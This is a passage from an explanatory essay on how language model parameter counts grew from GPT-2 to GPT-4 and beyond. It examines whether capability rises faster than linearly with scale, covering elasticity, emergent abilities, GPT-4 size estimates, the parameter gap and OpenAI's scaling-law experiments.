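# Growth in Language Model Parameter Counts, 2019 to 2023, and Whether Capabilities Rise Faster than Linearly with Scale

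## What model size means and what "faster than linearly" claims

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One is chosen and added to the input, and repeating this process produces sentences, answers and computer code. The best-known series is OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. These models grew roughly a thousandfold in size between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, if outside estimates of GPT-4's undisclosed size are right, and the later models could do many things the earlier ones could not.

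Even critics of the more dramatic claims accept that models become more effective as they grow, Quanta Magazine (2024) reported. Writers disagree about the rate. Some hold that capability grows faster than linearly with size, so that a model twice as big is more than twice as good, while others expect the returns to shrink. Settling the question requires knowing what people mean by "size," "good" and "faster than linearly." They use the last phrase for at least three different things.

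### Parameters, data and compute

A language model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its parameters, adds up the products, applies some simple fixed functions, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start at random values. The training program feeds in text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The parameters stay fixed after training ends.

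One number is a crude description of a network, which also has a depth, a width and other features of shape. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) give some reason to accept it anyway: performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on shape. (N in that paper leaves out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, so two counts for the same model can differ with the convention.)

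A more serious problem is that parameter counts cover two kinds of network. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. GPT-3 is dense, and so is Meta's later Llama 3.3 70B, which the research group Epoch AI discusses in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 had 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times as many as GPT-3, but each token passed through only one or two experts. The blog post *How Language Models Have Scaled* puts the training cost of such trillion-parameter models at roughly that of GPT-3. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has a total parameter count and a much smaller active count, so a chart that compares its total with a dense model's count is comparing different quantities.

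Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For a dense model trained on D tokens,

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter in total: about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustments. Pythia, a family of open text models, includes one with 6.9 billion parameters. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) gives its training data as about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute is C ≈ 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameter count.

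Developers seldom enlarge a model without changing anything else, and they often train it on more text too. Under the formula, a model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute to train on the same text, and a hundred times if the amount of text also grows tenfold. If the larger model does better after both increases, some of the improvement comes from the extra text, which a graph of performance against N alone doesn't show.

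### Loss, benchmarks and prompts

There are two common ways to measure how good a model is, and they can give very different pictures of the same improvement.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a text, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token given the preceding text. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.3 when p is 0.1, and zero when p is 1. The loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. It cannot reach zero on real text, because a writer could have continued most sentences in several ways. Even very small improvements in prediction lower the loss. For example, if p rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the penalty falls from 4.61 to 4.42, although the model would still almost never produce that token.

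A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes MMLU, a suite of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. StoryCloze gives a model the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the right ending than to a wrong one, so guessing earns 50%. Arithmetic tests often use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Under this rule, answering 84 to 47 + 38 earns zero, the same as any other wrong answer, even though it is off by only one.

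A newly trained model only continues text, so a tester has to write the question as text whose natural continuation is the answer. Few-shot prompting does this by putting a few solved examples at the start of the input. The prompt might contain three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word without a translation. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) stresses that this involves no training. The parameters do not change, so the model relies on what it has already learned to make use of the examples.

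### Three claims under one phrase

**More than proportional returns.** This is the strict sense of the phrase. Economists measure such things with elasticity: the percentage change in a score S for a one per cent change in size N. Between two models,

elasticity = ln(S₂/S₁) / ln(N₂/N₁).

At an elasticity of 1, doubling the parameter count doubles the score. Above 1, the score grows faster than in proportion to the parameter count, and below 1 it grows more slowly. At 0.5, for example, doubling the score takes four times as many parameters.

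Some measured exponents are very small. Cuervo and Marxer fitted the scores of Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as powers of training compute. The exponents were 0.066 on BLIMP, a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, 0.046 on StoryCloze, and 0.039 on an easier version of StoryCloze with off-topic wrong endings. At 0.066, ten times the compute multiplies the score by 1.16. If parameters and training text grow in proportion, parameter count grows as the square root of compute, so the exponents on parameter count are twice as large, or at most about 0.13.

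Those figures, like every elasticity in this debate, depend on which score is treated as zero. Suppose a model scores 55% on a two-option test and a model twice its size scores 62%. Measured from zero, the elasticity is 0.17, far below proportional. Measured from the 50% expected from guessing, the score rises from 5 to 12 points and the elasticity is 1.26, which is above proportional. In general, measuring from chance multiplies the elasticity for a small change by S/(S − chance), where S is the score. On a two-option test, that factor is 11 at a score of 55% and 2.7 at 80%. The Pythia scores come from tests of this kind.

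Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raise the underlying problem in discussing a different claim, that smarter AI systems would design still smarter ones at a proportionate rate. They point out that a quantity can grow in proportion to another only if it can be multiplied by a constant. If levels of intelligence only have an order, one system can be more intelligent than another, but it makes no sense to call it twice as intelligent. A percentage of correct answers can be multiplied, but extending a claim about that percentage to "capability" takes a further argument.

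*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) combined benchmark results into a single general-ability score and compared it with parameter counts for 577 models. The score rose sharply between 100 million and about 10 billion parameters and only gradually from 30 billion to 80 billion. A score of this type has an arbitrary zero, so its elasticity with respect to parameter count is not meaningful, even though the pattern looks like diminishing returns.

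Percentage scores also cannot exceed 100%. A score that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold, so a benchmark could show proportional growth across a thousandfold increase in model size only if the smallest model scored 0.1% or less. On such tests, the strict claim can hold only over part of the range of model sizes.

In the **sudden appearance** version of the claim, a score stays flat, often at the level of guessing, over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. Researchers call such an ability emergent, which the 2022 definition describes as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) still presents the original finding as a sharp increase in accuracy at certain scales. A second claim usually accompanies this one, that nobody could have predicted the size at which the climb would begin. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large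 Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) separates the two as "sharpness" and "unpredictability", a useful distinction because a score could show either one without the other.

**Acceleration over time.** In this version the horizontal axis is the calendar, and the claim is that AI systems improve by more each year than the year before. Yearly acceleration doesn't establish what the returns to size are. A thousandfold growth in size over four years is about 5.6-fold a year. At that pace, a score with an elasticity of only 0.1 with respect to size would still rise 19% a year, so progress would be exponential over time even though returns to size were very poor. If the score instead gained 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, it would rise by a steady 7.5 points a year, with no acceleration. A real calendar trend also reflects better data and training methods, which are separate from N.

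Exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, according to a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues cited in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert* (2023), which compared chatbots at scientific writing, found a similar pattern in language models, with parameter counts growing faster than exponentially while scores on its own test rose linearly. This evidence is weak because the comparison covered few models and relied on a guessed size for GPT-4, but it shows that progress in those years could look unimpressive relative to the growth in parameter counts.

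### How to read a logarithmic axis

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from how graphs show model size. Model sizes span several powers of ten, so researchers usually plot N on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 100 billion to 1 trillion, although the second adds a hundred times as many parameters. The table gives four invented sets of scores out of 100.

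| Shape on a logarithmic axis | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion | Points per added billion, first step | Points per added billion, last step | Elasticity, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Upward bend | 20 | 25 | 35 | 55 | 0.56 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| Late jump from guessing level | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.48 |
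| Exactly proportional | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The steepness of a curve doesn't by itself show whether a score rises faster than linearly with parameter count. On the straight line, each tenfold step adds the same number of points, so the gain per added parameter falls to a tenth of what it was. On the upward-bending curve, the gain doubles with each step, but each step adds ten times as many parameters as the last, so the gain per added parameter falls to a fifth. The late jump would count as a sudden appearance, but tripling the score over a tenfold step is still less than proportional growth. The ratio is this low because the score started from the 25 points that guessing earns. A jump from 1 to 60 over the same step would have an elasticity of 1.8, above the 1 that marks proportional growth.

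The proportional scores form a straight line through zero on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, they stay near the bottom for most of the graph and then rise steeply, so a reader could mistake proportional growth for a sudden jump.

A common objection to reports of emergent abilities is that plotting model size on a logarithmic axis creates the apparent jump. Jason Wei, a co-author of the 2022 definition, responded a year later in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He redrew one of the original graphs with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there. He also argued that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers enlarge models by multiples, as Google did with its PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The redrawn graph is good evidence that the axis didn't create the jump in that case, but it doesn't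 establish that scores rise more than proportionally with model size in general. Between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, a score does so if it grows by a factor of more than about 1.9, and it may not do so on either side of the spike.

### How people have stated the claim

Published versions of the claim rarely specify which meaning is intended. The one closest to claiming more than proportional returns is in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where the pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes of GPT-3, released in May 2020, that the increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". In economics, returns diminish whenever each added unit improves performance by less than the one before, as happens when performance rises in a straight line against size on a logarithmic axis. Read that way, the statement is very strong, and Gwern gives no exponent for it. Gwern then describes the benefits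 of scale as continuing, which suggests the milder meaning that bigger models kept getting better.

The blog post *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here's why* (2023) quotes Carpenter's May 2023 description of emergent behaviour: "1% performance for 3B parameters, then 95% performance for 6B parameters". Carpenter is describing both a sudden appearance and more than proportional returns, since performance rises 95-fold when the parameter count doubles. The implied elasticity is ln 95 / ln 2, or about 6.6. But Carpenter added "kind of thing" and named no model or test, so the numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

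Philosophers writing about AI risk have adopted a looser version of the idea. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2024) write that models trained with more compute "tend to nonlinearly develop new capabilities". The phrase "new capabilities" suggests that abilities appear suddenly. "Nonlinearly" doesn't specify whether capabilities rise faster or slower than linearly, since a curve of diminishing returns is also nonlinear, and again there is no exponent.

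The version of the claim that reached the most people is that capabilities accelerate over time. In February 2023, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that AI's capacities "expand exponentially as the technology advances". The only rate they give in support is that the complexity of AI models had recently been doubling every few months, which measures what developers put into the models rather than what the models can do.

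## The record of model sizes from 2019 to 2023 and since

Almost every leading developer published parameter counts until 2023, so the counts are one way to check the claim that AI models were doubling in complexity every few months. The table lists thirteen models often cited in arguments about scale.

| Model | Date | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Size disclosed? |
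|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | all | Yes |
| Megatron-LM | Sep 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | all | Yes |
| T5 | Oct 2019 | Google | 11 billion | all | Yes |
| Turing-NLG | Feb 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | all | Yes |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | all | Yes |
| GShard | Jun 2020 | Google | 600 billion | about 1.5 billion | Yes |
| Switch Transformer | Jan 2021 | Google | 1.6 trillion | about 1.5 billion | Yes |
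| Megatron-Turing NLG | Oct 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | all | Yes |
| Gopher | Dec 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | all | Yes |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | all | Yes |
| PaLM | Apr 2022 | Google | 540 billion | all | Yes |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | Meta | 65 billion | all | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | OpenAI | about 1.8 trillion (estimate) | about 280 billion (estimate) | No |

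Ten of the thirteen models are dense, so their parameter counts are directly comparable. GShard, a translation system, and Switch Transformer both passed GPT-3's total within eight months of its release, but each used only about as many parameters per token as GPT-2. In November 2021, Alibaba reached 10 trillion parameters with M6, a mixture-of-experts model. According to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese article from August 2026, Alibaba trained M6 in ten days on 512 GPUs, using about 1% of the energy that GPT-3 took, and today's small open models outperform it. M6 was not far stronger than other models of its day, so total parameter count alone does not determine a model's strength.

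Chinchilla and LLaMA are in the table because they are small. Following a new scaling law, DeepMind gave Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained it on more than four times as much text. Meta made a similar choice with LLaMA.

### Where the estimate for GPT-4 comes from

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without revealing much about how it worked, as Fortune (2023) reported that week. Ten days after the release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated in one sentence that the model had 1 trillion parameters. The reporter had spoken to eight people familiar with Musk's break with OpenAI but attributed the number to none of them, and OpenAI declined to comment.

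The higher figure goes back to *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a June 2023 episode of the Latent Space podcast. In it, George Hotz, founder of the driving-automation company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, a total of 1.76 trillion. Hotz claimed to know only "some rough numbers on the weights and stuff", and the hosts warned listeners that the discussion was "mostly rumor". *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (The Decoder, 2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a founder of PyTorch, software that many AI developers use. Chintala said he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were passing the information around without wanting to say it aloud.

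Three weeks later, Patel and Wong (2023) of the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They credited "many sources" without naming any, and sold the details to subscribers, who leaked them almost at once. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Every token passes through two of the experts, and OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens. The AI commentator Alan Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, repeats another leaked figure, about 280 billion active parameters per token.

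These numbers are consistent with each other. Two experts have 222 billion parameters in total, which leaves about 58 billion for the parts of the network that every token uses. Sixteen experts plus those shared parts total 1.83 trillion.

The two accounts are weaker support than they look, because they may not be independent. Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree on the number of experts, but their totals are within about 3% of each other, and Hotz's 220 billion parameters per expert almost exactly matches the combined size of SemiAnalysis's two active experts. Both could easily have received different versions of the same information.

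Patel and Wong also gave an engineering argument, which supports the mixture-of-experts design better than it supports any particular size. To generate a token, the hardware has to load every active parameter from memory. By their calculation, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second, enough for a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per thousand tokens. So if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it can't be using all of them for each token. The claim that it has that many still rests on the unnamed sources.

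In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same total. According to Chiang's transcript in *Think in Context*, Huang said OpenAI's latest model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters but did not name the model. AIwire (2024) reported that he was referring to GPT-4. Nvidia supplies the chips for such models, so Huang may well have known the actual number, but the figure had been public for eight months and he could have been repeating it.

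Huang also put the training compute at 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 to 5 × 10²⁵. The leaked figures give a similar total of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ (6 × 280 billion active parameters × 13 trillion tokens). The agreement is partly luck, because Huang multiplied the total parameter count by "several trillion" tokens, while the standard formula would use the active count and SemiAnalysis reported 13 trillion tokens.

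GPT-4's parameter count is still unconfirmed, and 1.8 trillion remains a plausible but very uncertain estimate. Epoch AI's database of large models labels an entry "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. Even if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, GPT-4 could have anywhere from 600 billion to 5.4 trillion parameters.

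### How much the models grew

The growth factor depends heavily on which models and which parameters go into it.

| Comparison | Growth factor | Months | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, total parameters (estimate) | 1,200 | 49 | 4.8 months |
| GPT-2 to PaLM, both dense | 360 | 38 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, active parameters (estimate) | 190 | 49 | 6.5 months |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, both dense | 117 | 15 | 2.2 months |
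| GPT-3 to GPT-4, total parameters (estimate) | 10 | 34 | 10 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, active parameters (estimate) | 1.6 | 34 | 50 months |

The familiar "thousandfold" increase is the factor of 1,200 in the top row, which compares GPT-2, a dense model, with the total parameter count of GPT-4, a mixture-of-experts model. The best-documented factor is the 360 between GPT-2 and PaLM, because both models are dense and their developers published the counts. GPT-4 has only about 190 times as many active parameters as GPT-2, and about half as many as PaLM. Starting from GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters in June 2018, would raise the factor of 1,200 to about 15,000.

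Most of the growth came in one step, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters in about fifteen months, which is 6.9 doublings. The whole period from GPT-2 to GPT-4 contains 10.2 doublings in total parameters and 7.5 in active ones, and GPT-2 to PaLM contains 8.5. Other companies' models had reached 8.3, 11 and then 17 billion parameters between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced only three months earlier. A doubling "every few months" therefore fairly describes 2019 and early 2020, but the GPT series grew much more slowly after that.

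"Most" here refers to multiples. In absolute numbers the later step was far larger, since GPT-3 had about 174 billion more parameters than GPT-2, and GPT-4 had an estimated 1.6 trillion more than GPT-3. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should have brought more progress than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 if every doubling brings a fixed gain, and less if every added billion parameters does.

The uncertainty about GPT-4's size matters little for judging whether returns are proportional to scale. Suppose a score rose tenfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Its elasticity would be 0.32 if the model grew 1,200-fold and 0.44 if it grew 190-fold. If the 1.8 trillion estimate were wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the elasticity would be between 0.28 and 0.38. All of these values are far below 1, the elasticity at which returns would be proportional.

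### The trend across 238 systems

Thirteen well-known models are weak evidence about the field as a whole. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 238 machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022, and gives parameter counts for systems used in language, vision, games and other areas. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, was widely accepted by experts as historically important, advanced the state of the art on a relevant benchmark or task, or ran in an important product such as a major search engine. The dataset includes only the largest model from each paper.

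Up to 2018, model sizes grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude (about 26%) a year, doubling every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022, they grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude (nearly eightfold) a year, doubling every 4.2 months. Language models and the mixed "other" category accelerated most, while vision models grew more moderately. In the fit for 2018 to 2022, a system's date accounts for only 31% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.31).

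Villalobos and colleagues suspected that this single trend line ran through two separate groups. The 102 systems below 20 billion parameters grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every eight months. The 27 systems above 70 billion had no trend, with an R² of 0.00. Language models in that upper group seemed to get smaller over time, mostly because of two early mixture-of-experts models, GShard and Switch Transformer. Without those two, the line was flat. On this reading, part of the apparent eightfold annual growth came from the sudden arrival in 2020 of a group of very large models, whose sizes then stayed about the same.

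The flat line for models above a fixed size may understate growth, because as typical sizes rise, more new models cross the threshold and enter at the bottom of the group. The researchers also warned that dividing so few points by both date and size risks overfitting, or finding patterns in noise. The record for a dense model did rise during those years, from 175 billion to 540 billion parameters. But that threefold rise in two years is modest next to the 117-fold rise before it, so the overall finding that growth slowed still holds.

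### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Between the two groups lay a stretch with almost no models in it. The software engineer Derek Jones had noticed it first, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced it. They assumed that sizes follow a single exponential trend with random scatter:

log(s) = βt + ε,

where s is a system's size, t its date, β the growth rate and ε a random error from a normal distribution. They fitted the growth rate and the amount of scatter to the real data, drew 238 imaginary systems on the same dates, and measured the widest empty stretch between any two groups of at least ten systems. They repeated this 10,000 times. A gap as wide as the real one had a probability of around 10⁻⁵. Using only language models, of which there were 71, with 12 above the gap, the probability was 0.02. For the "other" category it was 0.23, so chance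 could easily explain the gap there.

The figure of 0.02 is more informative, because ten thousand runs are too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁵ directly. The simulation also assumes a steady growth rate, but the same dataset shows a sharp acceleration in 2018, so some of the mismatch may come from using the wrong trend. The simulation is still moderately good evidence that developers of notable language models were avoiding the range.

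Teams did build some models in this range. PaLM had a 62-billion-parameter version and the Korean model HyperCLOVA a 39-billion-parameter one, but the dataset left out smaller versions of larger models. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, which met none of the criteria for notability. The paper discusses several possible reasons why so few teams made a model in this range their largest.

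Jones suggested that above roughly 50 billion parameters, it makes more sense to use a purpose-built supercomputer than rented cloud hardware. This fits the facts poorly, because developers trained most of the models on both sides of the gap with chips that cloud companies rent out.

A related explanation is limited GPU memory. One GPU of the time could hold only 1 to 2 billion parameters during training, and a single machine with 8 or 16 GPUs could hold about 20 billion. A larger model has to be split across machines, which takes difficult engineering and relies on slower connections. Because any model above 20 billion needs this work, a team that does it may as well go well beyond that size. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that this threshold exists, but the practitioners they wrote to didn't mention it as a major factor in their decisions. Memory also limited the use of finished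 models, because one GPU could run a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta, however, released its 175-billion-parameter OPT with the stated aim of widening access, even though running it took 16 GPUs.

Differences in wealth don't explain the gap either. Rich companies, unlike universities, could afford large models, but they also built many below the gap, and it's unclear why they would skip the sizes in between.

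The explanation with the most support is competition with GPT-3. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so a team that wanted to beat it at generating text had to build something at least as large or find a new method. Teams that weren't competing with it had no reason to go beyond 20 billion parameters. The list of models fits this explanation fairly well. Models above the gap mostly set records for generating English or Chinese text, while those below it mostly served other languages, tested new methods or came from independent groups. Under this explanation, a gap should follow every big jump in size, but none followed Word2Vec, an earlier language system that was also about ten times larger than its predecessors. The researchers expected that there were several causes and did not claim to know how much each contributed.

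They also predicted that the gap would close within a couple of years, and it did. In February and March 2023 alone, developers announced LLaMA at 65 billion parameters, BloombergGPT at 50 billion and Falcon at 40 billion. The gap therefore seems more likely to have been a temporary effect of competition and hardware than a result of anything special about models of that size.

### What a sample of notable models can show

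A dataset like this records the models that prominent developers chose to build and publish. It can show when growth accelerated and how large the largest published models were in a given year. It is a poor guide to the typical model and an even worse guide to the benefits of size.

Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the dataset that covered 139 systems, lists its biases. Its compilers favoured academic papers, recent work, publications in English and systems they found interesting. They also favoured papers whose parameter counts were easy to find, especially papers about models built to test how large a model could be. Favouring those models pushes the apparent trend upward. The largest entry was a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, not a language model.

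The 2022 dataset also selects partly for success. One way for a model to qualify was to beat the state of the art, so a very large model that gained little from its size was less likely to be included. Anyone who used the dataset to compare size with performance would overestimate how much size improves performance.

Epoch AI nonetheless argued that, because language models began to grow much faster somewhere between 2016 and 2018, "returns to scale must have increased". This doesn't follow, because developers might have enlarged their models when chips became cheaper or investors gave them more money. They might also have only just noticed an advantage that larger models had always had, which the same article lists as an open question. And a company will keep building larger models under diminishing returns as long as each improvement is worth more than it costs.

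### Smaller leading models in 2023 and 2024

After GPT-4, the leading models got smaller. The strongest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can count. In December 2024, the two best open-weight models on an index combining many benchmarks were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, less than half as many as GPT-3. Both were dense, and Epoch AI noted that both did better overall than the original GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was larger, at 405 billion parameters, but still smaller than PaLM.

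Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the sizes of closed models from their price and speed. A smaller model needs less memory traffic for each token, so a company can run it faster and more cheaply. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for its successor GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. GPT-4o's price and speed fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters.

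Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens. A company with very good engineering might just break even running a model as large as GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, so Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was considerably smaller than GPT-4, at around 400 billion parameters.

Erdil said the GPT-4o estimate could be off by a factor of 2, but the true uncertainty is probably greater. The method estimates GPT-4o's size as a fraction of GPT-4's, so any error in the 1.8 trillion figure for GPT-4 causes a proportional error in the result. Price and speed also depend on profit margins, software and, above all, the number of active parameters. A model with a large total could still be cheap and fast if few of its parameters were active. The method therefore provides good evidence that GPT-4o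 needed much less computation per token than GPT-4, but weaker evidence that it had 200 billion parameters in total.

Erdil's main explanation for the change was demand. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than the companies had planned for, and the cost of running a model became comparable to the cost of training it, so it made sense to train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal if training were the only expense. Meta did this with its 70-billion-parameter models, training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, for instance by training on text the larger one has written. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models.

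The scaling law behind Chinchilla also favored smaller models, because it called for fewer parameters and more data for a given amount of compute. Models that reason at length before they answer were another reason to keep sizes down, since speed becomes much more valuable if a model writes ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees. Finally, companies had begun to use compute to produce high-quality artificial training text, which adds to the compute used for training without making the model any larger.

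In April 2023, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the race for faster processor clock speeds, which chipmakers eventually gave up.

Epoch AI did not expect the shrinkage to last, because the switch to a new scaling law could happen only once and better hardware would make larger models affordable. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, but thought it more likely than not that leading models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

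### The return to trillions of parameters

The counts that developers of open-weight models have published since then show a clear rise in totals.

| Model | Date | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total divided by active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | Meta | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
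| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| Qwen3.8 | Aug 2026 | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Aug 2026 | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |

Kimi K3 has about one and a half times as many total parameters as GPT-4 is estimated to have. Developers returned to trillions of parameters by building mixture-of-experts models in which each token uses only about 3% or 4% of the network. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes parameters as "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities" but doesn't specify total or active parameters, which makes the description hard to interpret. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3, which came out six years earlier, but only 0.6 times as many active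 parameters.

The leading American companies still don't publish the sizes of their best models, so all figures for those models are estimates. Chang reported outside estimates that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have trillions of parameters, but did not say who made the estimates. In August 2026, TMTPost gave figures of 3 to 5 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, nearly 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and a rumoured 10 trillion for GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. These figures deserve little weight because the article has basic errors, including a reference to Mythos 5 as an OpenAI model and a count of 3.5 trillion parameters for Qwen3.8, which actually has 2.4 trillion. Other analysts have tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall.

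Even if Mythos 5 does have 8 trillion parameters, that is only 4.4 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 39 months earlier. That is a doubling about every 18 months, compared with every 2.2 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

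## Training runs that measure loss against model size

Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 can't show how much the extra parameters contributed, because much else changed too. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of size better. Researchers train models of many sizes with the same recipe, measure each model's loss, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. Two sets of these experiments, at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, strongly influenced the model sizes developers chose.

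### OpenAI's experiments

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. They used about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or nearly six passes through the text. By then a model was usually close to the lowest loss it could reach. The team measured loss on text held back from training.

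As long as the amount of text and training didn't limit the models, loss followed a power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³.

The constant N_c depends on how the software divides text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent determines how quickly loss falls as models grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a reduction of 5%. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by 1000^−0.076, or 0.59, a reduction of 41%.

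The trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size. Loss also fell in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, although the models had trained only on the Reddit-linked pages. The models' shape made little difference. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that loss also follows a power law in the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and in compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Larger models learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping well before its loss stopped falling. The paper recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

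### DeepMind's experiments

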